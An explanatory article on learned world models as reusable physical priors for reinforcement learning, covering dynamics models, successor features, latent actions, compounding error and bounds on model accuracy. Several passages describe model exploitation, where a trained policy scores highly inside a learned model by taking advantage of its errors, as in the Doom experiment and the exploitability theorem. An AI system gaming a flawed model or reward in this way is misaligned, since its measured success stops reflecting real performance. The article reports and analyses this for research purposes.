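# Learned models of the physical world as reusable priors for reinforcement learning

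## What is a learned prior of the physical world?

A learned prior of the physical world is knowledge of how things move and respond to actions. A machine learns it from earlier data, such as video, sensor logs or recordings of robots at work, and starts each new task with it. Most research on these priors is in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward. An RL system usually starts each task from nothing, so it has to rediscover, through many failures, that a dropped object falls and a pushed one slides. Roboticists would like to supply this knowledge in advance so that the machine has to learn only what is specific to the task.

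### The reinforcement learning loop

When a robot arm has to move a cup from a table to a shelf, the *state* is the condition of the arm and its surroundings at a given moment, including the joint angles and the cup's position, weight, fullness and slipperiness. The robot's sensors capture only part of this in an *observation*, such as a camera image and a set of joint readings. The robot then takes an *action*, such as a motor command that lasts a tenth of a second. The state changes, the robot receives a new observation, and a formula written by engineers computes the *reward*, a number that might be 1 once the cup stands on the shelf, −1 for a spill and 0 the rest of the time. The *policy* is the rule that picks the next action from what the system has observed. It is usually a neural network, and training consists of changing it.

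Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, formally defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over all the steps of an attempt. The sum is an expected value because the same command does not always have the same result. At the start, the policy is close to random, so the arm waves about, hits the table, tips the cup over, and almost never earns the reward of 1 that would mark a useful sequence of actions.

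This hardly matters in a video game, because software can run thousands of copies at once, faster than real time. A physical robot arm can't be sped up that way. In *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe RL on physical robots as slow, expensive, hard to reset and potentially unsafe. RL experiments on simple video games often use 10 million frames of play. A robot whose camera takes ten frames a second would need more than eleven days of continuous movement to collect as many, with someone there to put the cup back and clean up when it breaks.

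All that effort produces only one skill. If the owner next wants the cup in the dishwasher, the reward changes, but the cup's weight and the way it slips do not. A plain RL system must still learn its policy again from scratch, as Oh (2026) points out in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*.

### World models and their uses

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given the past and a chosen action. In its simplest form it is a probability distribution:

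p(next state | state, action)

This reads as "the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action taken". It approximates the *dynamics*, the way the state changes in response to actions, regardless of the goal.

The model predicts a distribution rather than a single outcome because the same action can end in different ways. When a gripper closes on a wet cup, the cup usually rises with the gripper but occasionally slips out and stays on the table. A model that could predict only one outcome might predict the average of the two, a cup hanging halfway up in the air, which never happens. A distribution can put most of its probability on the lift and a little on the slip.

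Since the robot never has the full state, practical models use the history of observations and actions to predict either the next observation or a compressed numerical code for it. Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the outcomes that followed each action in recorded transitions. To look further ahead, the system feeds each prediction back in as the next input. This produces an *imagined rollout*, a sequence of actions and the outcomes the model predicts for them. The number of steps in the rollout is its *horizon*.

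Writers disagree about how much the term "world model" should cover. Zhu accepts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Hou and colleagues require the model's predictions to show how the future depends on the robot's actions, so a network that only produces plausible video does not qualify. This stricter definition is the useful one for control, because a convincing video of a cup rising doesn't help decide which motor command would raise it. Models that meet the stricter definition are called *action-conditioned*.

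A robot can use such a model to plan its movements. Before each movement, the system proposes many sequences of actions, uses the model to predict where each would end, and scores each predicted ending by how close it is to the goal, which might be a photograph of the cup on the shelf. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then takes a new observation and plans again. This procedure is called model predictive control. The constant replanning corrects some of the model's mistakes but requires a lot of computing between movements.

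Engineers can also do the heavy computation beforehand by training a policy on imagined rollouts. The policy then makes its thousands of early mistakes in the model instead of with the real table, shelf and cup. These rollouts need rewards too, which come from either a second network that predicts reward or a program that scores the predicted images. Once trained, the policy chooses actions without planning.

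The remaining use is testing. Before trying two policies on real cups, an engineer can run both in the model and compare how often the predicted cup ends up on the shelf. Hou and colleagues describe WorldEval, a study of whether a world model can replace real trials for ranking different policies and successive versions of one policy. Even if the predicted success rates are inaccurate, they are useful for choosing between policies as long as the ranking is correct.

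### Written physics, learned physics and the word "prior"

Long before neural networks, engineers predicted the results of actions by writing down the physics. A physics simulator also takes a state and an action and returns a next state, which it computes from equations of motion and from values for mass, friction and elasticity that somebody has to supply. It can restart an attempt from the same position any number of times. Because the equations are general, it can handle a throw or a collision that nobody has recorded.

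This is difficult because the engineer has to specify so much. For the cup, that includes the shape of the handle, the grip of a rubber fingertip on wet glaze and the sloshing of the coffee. Zhu names varied objects, contact and human behaviour as hard to simulate accurately. For this reason, a policy trained in a simulator often does worse on real hardware. Roboticists call this loss the *sim-to-real gap*.

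A learned model gets its regularities from examples, without being given explicit rules for effects such as friction. If cups in the recordings slip when wet, the network's parameters come to reflect that, along with many other regularities that no engineer thought to write down. The drawbacks are that this knowledge extends only as far as the examples do, and that the network contains no explicit equation for anyone to check.

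"Prior" has a stricter meaning in statistics. A Bayesian prior is a probability distribution over something unknown, fixed before the evidence comes in. The arm might start with a distribution over the weight of the cup, lift it, read the load on its motors, and update by Bayes' rule:

p(weight | reading) ∝ p(reading | weight) × p(weight)

The last term is the prior, and the rule determines how much weight it gets relative to the new reading. Zhu describes how robots use the same calculation to track a state they cannot observe directly.

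Learned priors in RL are usually less exact. Commonly, researchers *pretrain* a network on broad data, then *fine-tune* its parameters on a smaller dataset for one use. The "prior" is the set of parameter values from which fine-tuning starts. No rule fixes how much weight the old data should have relative to the new. That depends on practical choices, such as how long fine-tuning runs and how large its steps are, and enough fine-tuning can erase what the network learned in pretraining.

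### What the training data contain

Internet video is by far the most plentiful source. It shows many kinds of cups, kitchens, spills and collisions, but it doesn't record the actions that caused the movements. Zhu explains that a network trained on such video therefore averages over whatever behaviour the videos contain. Given footage of a hand approaching a cup, it may predict that the cup will rise, because people who reach for cups generally lift them. It cannot predict what would happen if the hand closed two centimetres to the left.

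Human first-person video, recorded by a camera on the wearer's head or chest, is closer to the robot's problem. It shows hands handling objects at close range, and tracked hand motion can substitute for a robot's actions. It is an imperfect substitute because a hand has five fingers and soft skin, while a typical gripper has two hard pads. In an inventory of datasets, Hou and colleagues list human video collections such as UniHand and PHSD as having only partial information about actions.

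Robot logs record camera images together with the commands the robot received, and an action-conditioned model needs both. Well-known collections are DROID, BridgeData V2 and Open X-Embodiment, the last of which pools data from many *embodiments*, meaning robot bodies with their own joints, sensors and commands. Every hour of such data requires a robot and usually a human operator. Hou and colleagues note that recoveries from failure are much scarcer than successful demonstrations, so a model may be trained on thousands of examples of cups reaching the shelf and hardly any of cups hitting the floor. This is a problem if the model is meant to predict accidents.

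Researchers therefore mix the sources. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a system that first learned to predict video from more than a million hours of internet footage with no action data. Its developers then used less than 62 hours of robot video from DROID to turn it into an action-conditioned model. They used this model to plan on Franka robot arms in two laboratories, where the arms picked up and placed objects to match a goal image without further training. Researchers can also use a small set of robot logs to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers the action that led from one observation to the next. This model can fill in the missing actions in ordinary video, though Zhu cautions that several actions may produce the same visible change.

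### From Dyna to pretrained physics

The idea of practising inside a learned model is more than thirty years old. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990) presented Dyna, a family of systems that learn alternately from the world and from a model of it that they build as they go. On a navigation task, one version used a single process to learn by trial and error, learn a model from the same experience, and plan better routes with that model. Sutton's 1991 overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, allowed for planning with world models that are "ofttimes incorrect".

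*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) applied the approach to raw images. One network compressed each frame of a game into a short list of numbers, and another predicted a distribution over the next list, given the action. Both learned from 10,000 runs of random play. In a car-racing game, where the model had no access to the reward, a controller with only 867 parameters used the model's outputs to score 906 on average, just above the 900 required to solve the game. Without the predictive network, the score was 632.

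They then used a scenario from the game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs. This time they trained the controller entirely inside the model and then moved it to the real game, where it survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to solve the task. This result required extra randomness in the model. With very little randomness, the controller scored 2,086 in the model and 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. This was an early case of *model exploitation*, in which a policy does well in the model by taking advantage of the model's errors.

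Each of these models was used for only one game. In *Task-Agnostic Dynamics Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Du and Narasimhan (2019) asked whether a network could learn some physics beforehand and use it in new games. In a workshop version of the paper, they noted that earlier attempts to build physics into RL required people to choose the form of the knowledge by hand. They wanted the network to learn this knowledge from video alone.

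A network called SpatialNet learned to predict the next frame of a video from the frames before it. Its training set was 4,500 clips, each 125 steps long, of circles and squares bouncing around a walled room. The network received no actions or rewards, so by the strict definition it was a video predictor and not yet a world model. The clips came from a physics engine, so the motion it had to work out from pixels was motion that engineers had programmed.

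In the second phase, the pretrained predictor joined an RL system on a new game. At each step it forecast three frames ahead, and the policy received those forecasts along with the current frame:

action = π(current frame, forecast 1, forecast 2, forecast 3)

The predictor went on learning from the new game all the while. The baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm that uses no model, which here received past frames in place of forecasts. In PhysShooter, a game in which a fixed player shoots at moving objects, Du and Narasimhan report these scores after 10 million frames:

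| What the system started with | Score in PhysShooter |
|---|---|
| No predictor (PPO) | 23.2 |
| Untrained predictor | 35.4 |
| Predictor pretrained on the physics clips | 42.3 |
| Predictor further trained on another game, PhysForage, then frozen | 30.3 |
| The same predictor, still learning | 53.7 |
| The same predictor, still learning, plus the policy from PhysForage | 40.4 |

Pretraining helped, but by less than a comparison with PPO alone would suggest. Of the 19 points between PPO and the pretrained system, about 12 came from adding a predictor and only 7 from pretraining it on the clips. Those 7 points seem to reflect something about motion. Pretraining on videos of objects that only blinked gave a score of 31.0, below that of the untrained predictor. After pretraining on the clips, a simple classifier given the network's internal activity could also identify a scene's drag as low,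 medium or high 70 per cent of the time. With an untrained network it was right 36 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing.

The benefit varied by game. In PhysGoal, where the agent must reach targets without collisions, the pretrained system scored 30.8 and PPO scored 17.9. In PhysForage, the pretrained system scored 50.6 and PPO 44.2, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. In a three-dimensional shooting game, PPO scored 0.86, the pretrained system 1.73, and a system that received the true future frames 4.16, which suggests that better prediction could have raised the pretrained system's score further.

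Du and Narasimhan also tested the system on Atari games, which look nothing like the clips. It beat PPO on 8 of the 10 games they had picked beforehand for their physical content, and on 31 of all 49. The score rose from 1,321 to 2,098 on Asteroids but barely changed on Assault. The two losses among the 10 were Pong and Ice Hockey, where the policies had found repetitive tricks that made predicting the ball or puck pointless. The main Atari comparison doesn't include an untrained predictor, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the physics clips and how much from looking ahead.

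The lower half of the table is the most relevant to reuse. A predictor that had already adapted to PhysForage gave the best result in PhysShooter, and it did better without the old policy than with it. The effect depended on the pair of games, since a predictor from PhysGoal scored only 42.8, barely more than the clips alone had achieved. It also depended on further learning, since the PhysForage predictor scored 30.3 when frozen, less than a network that started with random parameters and kept learning.

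## What can be reused when the task changes?

Du and Narasimhan's predictor may have done better without the old policy because a policy mixes knowledge of how objects move, which may still hold in a new game, with habits that were useful only under the old game's rewards. The argument for reusable world models depends on separating that knowledge from those habits.

Zhu writes a task g as a reward function r_g(state, action) and the dynamics as p(next state | state, action, e), where e is the environment, such as a particular kitchen. The dynamics do not depend on g, so a model of them should be reusable with any reward function in the same kitchen.

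Suppose a gripper is next to a cup, and the robot can either grip and raise the cup or push it to the left. With some made-up probabilities, the dynamics and two tasks might look like this:

| Outcome | Probability after "raise" | Probability after "push" | Reward for "lift it" | Reward for "push it left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in the air | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cup upright, further left | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
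| Cup on its side | 0 | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Cup where it was | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected reward of an action is the sum of each probability times the reward in the same row. For "lift it", raising the cup has an expected reward of 0.9 and pushing it has −0.2. For "push it left", raising has an expected reward of 0 and pushing has 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The best action changes with the task, but the probabilities, which are the part that takes practice to learn, stay the same.

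A learned model can be reused for a new task only if the reward depends on something the model predicts. A model that predicts where the cup is but not how warm the coffee is can't help with "bring the coffee while it's hot".

### Four kinds of reuse

The most direct way to reuse a dynamics model is to keep it and replace the reward. An agent can then plan with the model or train a new policy on imagined rollouts. In many existing models, the dynamics are hard to separate cleanly from the reward, because developers train the dynamics and a reward predictor together. According to *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026), the internal representations of such models can depend on the training reward. The dependence is complete in the game-playing system MuZero and partial in the Dreamer family, whose models also learn to reconstruct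 images.

Tamassia and colleagues modified DreamerV3 so that the reward predictor receives only a few named variables, such as the x and y coordinates of the agent. Everything else the model needs for prediction stays in its learned code. If the task is to reach a given square of a grid, the probability of reward becomes:

p(reward = 1) = p(x = x_goal) × p(y = y_goal)

One learned model can be reused for a new task by changing only the goal coordinates. The model was trained on navigation through four rooms and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and the goals were then moved to the opposite side. With no further training, planning in the model succeeded in 75.6 per cent of test attempts. The same planner succeeded in 79.3 per cent with a perfect simulator, so most failures seem to come from the limited search and not from the model.

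They also tested the ordinary DreamerV3, after relabelling its old experience with the new rewards and training a new reward predictor and policy on it. It adapted in none of the five environments, except for some success in the smallest grid when the whole world model was also retrained. In two of the five it had not reliably learned even the original task, so those failures are weak evidence about transfer. The modified model's best results require someone to supply the true values of the named variables during training, and a new task has to be expressible in those variables.

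The internal *representation*, the code into which a network compresses its observations, can also be reused. Engineers can freeze the encoder and train something new on its output. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (Huang, Yenamandra et al., 2026) does this with the image encoder of V-JEPA 2, training a different dynamics network on top. By Zhu's test, a representation is good if a policy that receives only the code can do as well as one that receives the full history of observations and actions. A code can be easy to predict and still fail this test. If an encoder turns every image into the same code, the next code is perfectly predictable but gives the policy no information. Whether a code passes also depends on the task, because a code that records position but not colour is enough for "lift the cup" but not for "fetch the red cup".

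Engineers can also start a policy from pretrained weights and let training change all of them. RT-2 and OpenVLA are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Their developers took networks pretrained on images and text and trained them further on robot demonstrations. A related approach trains one network to predict both actions and future images. Zhu points out that a typical arm command has seven numbers, while an image can contain hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so predicting images gives the network much more to learn from in each example. One such system, Fast-WAM, skips the image prediction when the robot is working and performs about as well as systems that generate images and actions together. Any knowledge of physics in its weights affects the action it outputs, but in this mode an engineer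 can't use the policy to predict what a different action would have done.

The remaining candidate is a model of reward or value. A reward model scores how well a task is going and can replace a hand-written reward formula. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) describes DiTaR, which derives rewards from a learned dynamics model. It converts the model's error e at each moment into a score, exp(−e), and rewards the policy for increases in that score. On simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, policies trained with these rewards had a final average success rate of 94.3 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for policies that had only the benchmark's own reward. Without the component that picks out task-relevant information, the rate was 67.2 per cent.

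A value model predicts the sum of future rewards under some policy. It is harder to reuse because it combines the dynamics, the policy and the reward in one number. For example, a value of 0.9 for raising the cup doesn't help to work out the value of raising it when the task is to push it left.

### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to make values reusable without predicting individual future states. They write the reward for each step as a product:

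reward = φ · w

Here φ (phi) is a list of features describing what happened in the step, and w is a list of weights for how much each feature is worth in the current task. For the cup, the features could be "in the air", "moved left" and "on its side", each either 1 or 0. The weights are then (1, 0, −1) for "lift it" and (0, 1, −1) for "push it left".

Since w is the same at every step, it can move outside the sum of future rewards:

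value = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ · w

The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The quantity ψ (psi) lists the *successor features*, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature from now on. In the one-step cup example, ψ is (0.9, 0, 0) for raising the cup and (0, 0.8, 0.2) for pushing it. Multiplying these by the two sets of weights gives the same four expected rewards as before. A new task needs only a new w, which the system can estimate by ordinary regression from a few observed rewards.

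However, ψ describes what happens under only one policy. Combining it with a new w gives that policy's value on the new task, where the policy may do badly. Barreto and colleagues therefore store a ψ for each policy the system has learned. In a new task, the system works out how well each stored policy would do after each available action, and takes the action with the highest score. The researchers proved that, if the values are exact, this method does at least as well as every stored policy. They also showed that the possible shortfall from the best policy shrinks as the new w gets closer to one the system has already practised.

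In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms and collected objects of three kinds, whose rewards changed at random 250 times. Successor features gave more than twice the average return of another method for reusing old policies, and that method did about twice as well as learning each task separately. In another experiment, a simulated two-joint arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the other 8. This improvement is less surprising because the designers had chosen the distances to all 12 targets as features, which gave the arm the quantities it needed for the 8 untrained tasks.

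A system can also learn features before it receives any reward. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes VISR, which learns features related to what the agent can control, along with a set of skills. VISR then estimates w after a short exposure to a new reward. The paper notes that tests of this kind keep the dynamics fixed, so they don't show what happens when both goals and dynamics keep changing.

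Successor features take less computation to use than a dynamics model, since scoring an action requires a multiplication instead of an imagined rollout. They are also more limited, because the system chooses between futures that its stored policies would produce, while a planner with a dynamics model can put together a sequence of actions that none of those policies would have followed. Changing w also can't penalise a spill unless a feature records it.

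### What does not carry over by itself

All of this assumes the dynamics stay the same, but in a real kitchen they often change. A heavier cup needs more force, and a glass can break. In Zhu's notation, a new object changes e, which the robot cannot observe directly. A model that receives the recent history can sometimes compensate, because the first centimetre of a lift gives evidence about the cup's weight. But it can learn to use that evidence only if its training data included cups of different weights.

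A new robot body changes what the commands mean. One robot in Huang and colleagues' experiments takes commands of 25 numbers, 16 of which control the joints of a hand. A model trained on a gripper with seven-number commands cannot take them as input. Commands also usually pass through a lower-level controller that turns a target position into motor currents, and Zhu notes that the model then learns how the arm and controller behave together. Replacing the controller software can therefore make the model's predictions wrong, even when the hardware and physics are unchanged.

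Cameras also miss much of what decides the outcome of a contact. A gripper squeezing a cup with 2 newtons of force can look exactly like one squeezing with 20, but the cup may slip at 2 newtons and crack at 20. A model that receives only images can at best spread its probability over both outcomes. Adding a force sensor to the robot does not fix a model whose training data had no force readings.

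The model may also be unreliable in states that the data never reached. If every recorded attempt was a lift, the "push" column of the cup table would be a guess, however accurate the "raise" column was. This matters more after the task changes, because a new reward tends to lead the robot to states it had no reason to visit before.

### Why video alone leaves the effects of actions open

Passive video has a more basic gap, which more footage of the same behaviour cannot fill. Suppose that in many videos of a hand closing on a wet cup, the cup rises 60 per cent of the time. Perhaps people always try to lift it, and it slips in 40 per cent of attempts. Or perhaps lifting always works, and people choose to do it only 60 per cent of the time. If a cup never rises unless someone lifts it, then:

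p(cup rises) = p(cup rises | lift) × p(lift)

Both 0.6 × 1 and 1 × 0.6 fit the videos perfectly. A robot deciding whether to lift the cup needs to know whether its chance of success is 60 or 100 per cent, but it can't tell from the videos.

Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, proved that this is a general problem when all the data come from one pattern of behaviour. Schur gives the example of a video of a television that keeps changing channel, where the television may be broken or someone off screen may have the remote control.

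Schur also worked out when different demonstrators can resolve the ambiguity. If a second person's cup rises 90 per cent of the time under the same conditions, lifting must work at least 90 per cent of the time, which rules out the first explanation. With enough people who behave differently enough, the data determine the effects of every distinguishable action. They don't determine which effect belongs to which command, but a few recordings with known actions can show that. The proof assumes that demonstrators affect the outcome only through the actions they choose. This is often false of internet video, since people have different hands and cups.

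The straightforward remedy is to record the commands, as robot logs do. Without recorded commands, researchers can train a network to infer *latent actions*, codes that stand in for the missing commands. An inverse dynamics model, trained here without real commands, turns two consecutive frames into a code. A forward model then predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Training both together pushes the code to contain whatever changed between the frames, ideally the action.

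*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) describes how to turn these codes into a working policy. The inverse model labels a large video collection with codes, and a policy learns to predict them from the current frame. An output layer then learns to translate the codes into real commands, using a much smaller set of recordings that include those commands.

However, some changes between two frames are not caused by an action. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified linear version of the method in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* and related it to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. This suggests that the code could represent a curtain blowing behind the cup instead of the hand's movement if the curtain changed more of the image. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee,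 Cho and colleagues (2026) proved for a linear model that the usual training objective puts background information from the next frame into the code. They also proved that training with some real action labels makes the codes more consistent across backgrounds.

Huang and colleagues' results fit this analysis. They trained latent actions on recordings of human hands, a humanoid robot and a Franka arm. When the latent actions came from images alone, those for the human hands and the humanoid clustered together, apart from those for the arm. Huang and colleagues suspect this was because the camera was on the head in the first two datasets and off to the side for the arm. The three sets of latent actions lined up well only when another network had to recover the real hand or gripper movements from them.

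To use such a model on a new robot, Huang and colleagues train a small network, the action projector, that converts the robot's commands into latent actions. This training still requires data from the new robot. For a two-armed robot with multi-fingered hands, they used 7,265 simulated attempts at moving kitchen objects, including failures.

### Models that keep only what one reward needs

Some of the most successful model-based systems predict only what they need to choose actions, although the arguments so far favour predicting as much as possible because nobody can be sure what the next task will depend on. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which reached superhuman play in the three board games without being given a model of their rules. MuZero compresses the observation into a hidden state. For each action it considers, it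 predicts the next hidden state, reward, value and policy, then searches through these predictions to choose a move. Its training never requires the hidden state to match a future image or board position.

The theory behind this approach comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Planning algorithms commonly use a model to compute one quantity over and over:

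E[reward + γ × v(next state)]

The expectation is over the actions a policy might take and the states that might follow, and v assigns a value to each state. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they give the same result for every combination of the two, so a planner working within that set can use either model. Suppose that raising the cup knocks over a neighbouring glass 30 per cent of the time, but a model predicts that the glass always stays upright. If the reward is only for lifting the cup, and a fallen glass doesn't get in the way, this model is value equivalent to an accurate one.

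Ignoring the glass saves some of a network's limited capacity. Predicting every pixel of a kitchen uses much of that capacity on details that don't affect the task. Grimm and colleagues proved that training a limited-capacity model to match all transitions can miss an exact value-equivalent model that it could have represented.

They also proved that a model can leave out less as it has to be right for more policies and value functions, until it can leave out nothing. A complete description of the dynamics in a world with ten states and two actions has 180 free numbers. If the model must be right for two independent policies and five independent value functions, at most 100 remain free. With the same two policies and ten independent value functions, none do, and only the correct model is left. A model much simpler than the world can therefore work for one reward but not for every possible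 reward.

MuZero's model is hard to reuse even when the reward stays the same. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on two simple control problems, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the models predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences earned. The errors were small over a few steps but grew as the models predicted further ahead, even for the agents' own behaviour. They were larger for sequences the agents were unlikely to choose.

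He and colleagues then had the MuZero agents plan with the model but without the learned policy that normally guides the search. Planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and worked only partly in Cart Pole. When the policy guided the search, it kept the search closer to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. So MuZero's strong play is not evidence that its model would be useful for a different goal, which would require unfamiliar actions as well as a new reward.

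The discarded details may include safety hazards. If the lifting reward never depended on the glass, or on a person's hand next to it, the model may make no predictions about either. Adding a penalty to the reward later does not restore that information. Engineers can include such penalties from the start, which makes the model keep the information they depend on, but this covers only the hazards that somebody listed in advance. Training the model to reconstruct its observations keeps more information but takes more computing. He and colleagues expect that this might also help models generalise when data are scarce, though they did not test it.

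## How accurate must a reused model be?

MuZero's predicted rewards were close to the real ones over a few steps but became less accurate further ahead. Other world models have the same weakness because each prediction in a rollout builds on the one before. The accuracy a model needs therefore depends on how many steps ahead a planner uses it to predict.

### How errors compound

If a model's first prediction puts a cup a millimetre too far left, its second prediction starts from the wrong place and adds an error of its own. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound on the total for models that predict a single next state. If each prediction on its own is wrong by at most e, then:

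error after k steps ≤ e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

L describes how the real dynamics treat small differences. Two cups that start a millimetre apart are at most L millimetres apart one step later. If a controller keeps pulling the cup towards a target, differences shrink and L is below 1. A cup sliding at constant speed keeps the difference, so L is 1. A tall glass starting to tip over magnifies it, so L is above 1. When e is one millimetre, the bound gives:

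| L | Error after 10 steps | Error after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 mm | 5 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 30 mm |
| 1.2 | 26 mm | 1.2 m |

Small errors matter more during contact, where a millimetre can determine whether the gripper catches the handle. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists such abrupt changes among the reasons long rollouts are brittle.

The bound also requires the model to be accurate in the states that the imagined rollout reaches, some of which may never occur in reality. For example, after several bad predictions, the model may have to predict what happens to a cup that is halfway inside the table, which no training data cover.

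What the model predicts affects how fast errors grow. In *SkyJEPA* (2026), a model of quadrotor drones that predicted a learned representation accumulated less error over long rollouts than one that predicted the drone's state directly.

### The simulation lemma

An engineer can't tell from a model's prediction error in millimetres how much reward a policy will lose. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved that if all of a model's transition probabilities and rewards are close enough to the true ones, every policy earns nearly the same total reward in the model as in the world. They used this result, called the *simulation lemma*, in an algorithm that explores an unknown environment and has to decide when it has visited a state often enough to rely on its statistics there. In their formula, doubling the number of states multiplies the required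 visits to each state by 16.

The modern version measures the model's error by δ (delta), the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong outcomes for any one state and action. For example, if raising a cup works 90 per cent of the time and the model predicts 88 per cent, the error for that state and action is 0.02.

The lemma also uses a measure of how far ahead rewards count. With a discount factor of γ per step, the *effective horizon* is h = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and with γ = 0.9 those after the tenth step carry 35 per cent of the total weight. If the reward for each step is between 0 and 1, the highest possible value of a policy is h.

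When the model's rewards are correct, the lemma becomes:

|value in the world − value in the model| ≤ h(h − 1)δ

Doubling a long horizon roughly quadruples this bound, which can become too large to be informative. With δ at 2 per cent and a horizon of 100, the error bound is 198, although no policy can be worth more than 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the excess to double counting. The usual proof adds another 2 per cent of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100 per cent. They instead tracked how much probability the world and the model still have in common. At least 1 − δ of it survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)^t is left after t steps. This gives:

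|value in the world − value in the model| ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

In the same example, the limit is now 66, still two-thirds of the maximum. Lobel and Parr used a two-state example to prove that no smaller bound holds in general. In a kitchen version of their example, a gripper earns 1 for every step it holds a cup. The real cup never slips, but the model predicts a slip with probability δ at each step, after which the cup stays on the floor. The real value and the value predicted by the model differ by exactly the bound.

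### When the model ranks policies in the wrong order

A planner can tolerate a large value error if it affects every policy equally. When a model overestimates every policy by 5, the best policy still comes out on top. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define model exploitation by the order of policies. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which:

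value of A > value of B in the world, and value of B > value of A in the model

Their main theorem shows that such pairs are almost unavoidable. It has three conditions. Both the world and the model must be *non-trivial*, meaning that some policies do better than others in each. The two must not be *equivalent*, so they must rank at least some policies differently. And the set of policies must contain at least one policy along with every sufficiently small change to it. The set of all policies that choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities meets this last condition, but a list of five fixed policies does not.

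The theorem can be explained by treating a policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, the world has a direction in which value rises fastest, and so does the model. If the two directions differ at any point, some small change to the policy raises its value in the model and lowers it in the world. A small step in the direction of that change and another in the opposite direction give two policies whose ranking in the model is the reverse of their ranking in the world. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that if the two directions agree everywhere, the world and the model must be equivalent, which the theorem's conditions exclude.

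The theorem also applies to the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best, and to policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state, so reversals are not limited to terrible policies. Small sets of policies can be exceptions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example with three policies that every possible model ranks correctly, but they know of no simple general test for when this happens.

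The theorem applies to model errors of any size, so low prediction error does not prevent exploitation. If two policies are almost equally good, a tiny error is enough to reverse their ranking. But the theorem shows only that such a pair exists. The two policies may differ negligibly in value, and training may never reach either one.

Experiments show that which details a model gets wrong can matter more than the size of its total error. In *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026), a simulated agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers added noise either to details that affected the task, such as the key's position, or to irrelevant ones, such as a wandering distractor. Two models had total errors within 1 per cent of each other, but planning succeeded 97 per cent of the time with one and 37 per cent with the other. Across 55 models, success correlated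 only weakly with total error (−0.25) but strongly with error on the relevant details (−0.84).

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, found a related effect in larger models. They returned a simulator to the same starting state and compared the predicted and real outcomes of 300 action sequences. They split the prediction error into a part common to all the sequences and a part that differed between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the part that differed ranked the sequences better than correcting only the common part. This is not a general rule, because in a separate test with another model, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks.

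They also report that removing the part of the training objective that keeps a model's codes distinct cut its prediction error by a factor of about 10,000 but lowered planning success on every task.

### The safe horizon

Since small reversals may be harmless, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a weaker property. A model is *ε-exploitable* if the world favours A by more than ε (epsilon) while the model favours B by more than ε. They then use Lobel and Parr's bound to calculate how far ahead a planner can look before a reversal of that size becomes possible. For rewards between 0 and 1, this *safe horizon* is:

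H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

No reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective horizon is at most H. Suppose an engineer will tolerate a reversal of 10 per cent of the maximum value. At an effective horizon of 10 steps, the maximum value is 10, so ε is 1 and the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ. With H = 10, δ can be at most 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent. At 100 steps, ε is 10 and δ can be at most about 0.11 per cent.

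For a robot that receives ten commands a second (10 Hz), the limits are:

| Effective horizon | Time at 10 Hz | Largest δ for a 10% reversal | Largest δ for a 1% reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1 second | 1.2% | 0.11% |
| 100 steps | 10 seconds | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| 600 steps | 1 minute | 0.019% | 0.0017% |

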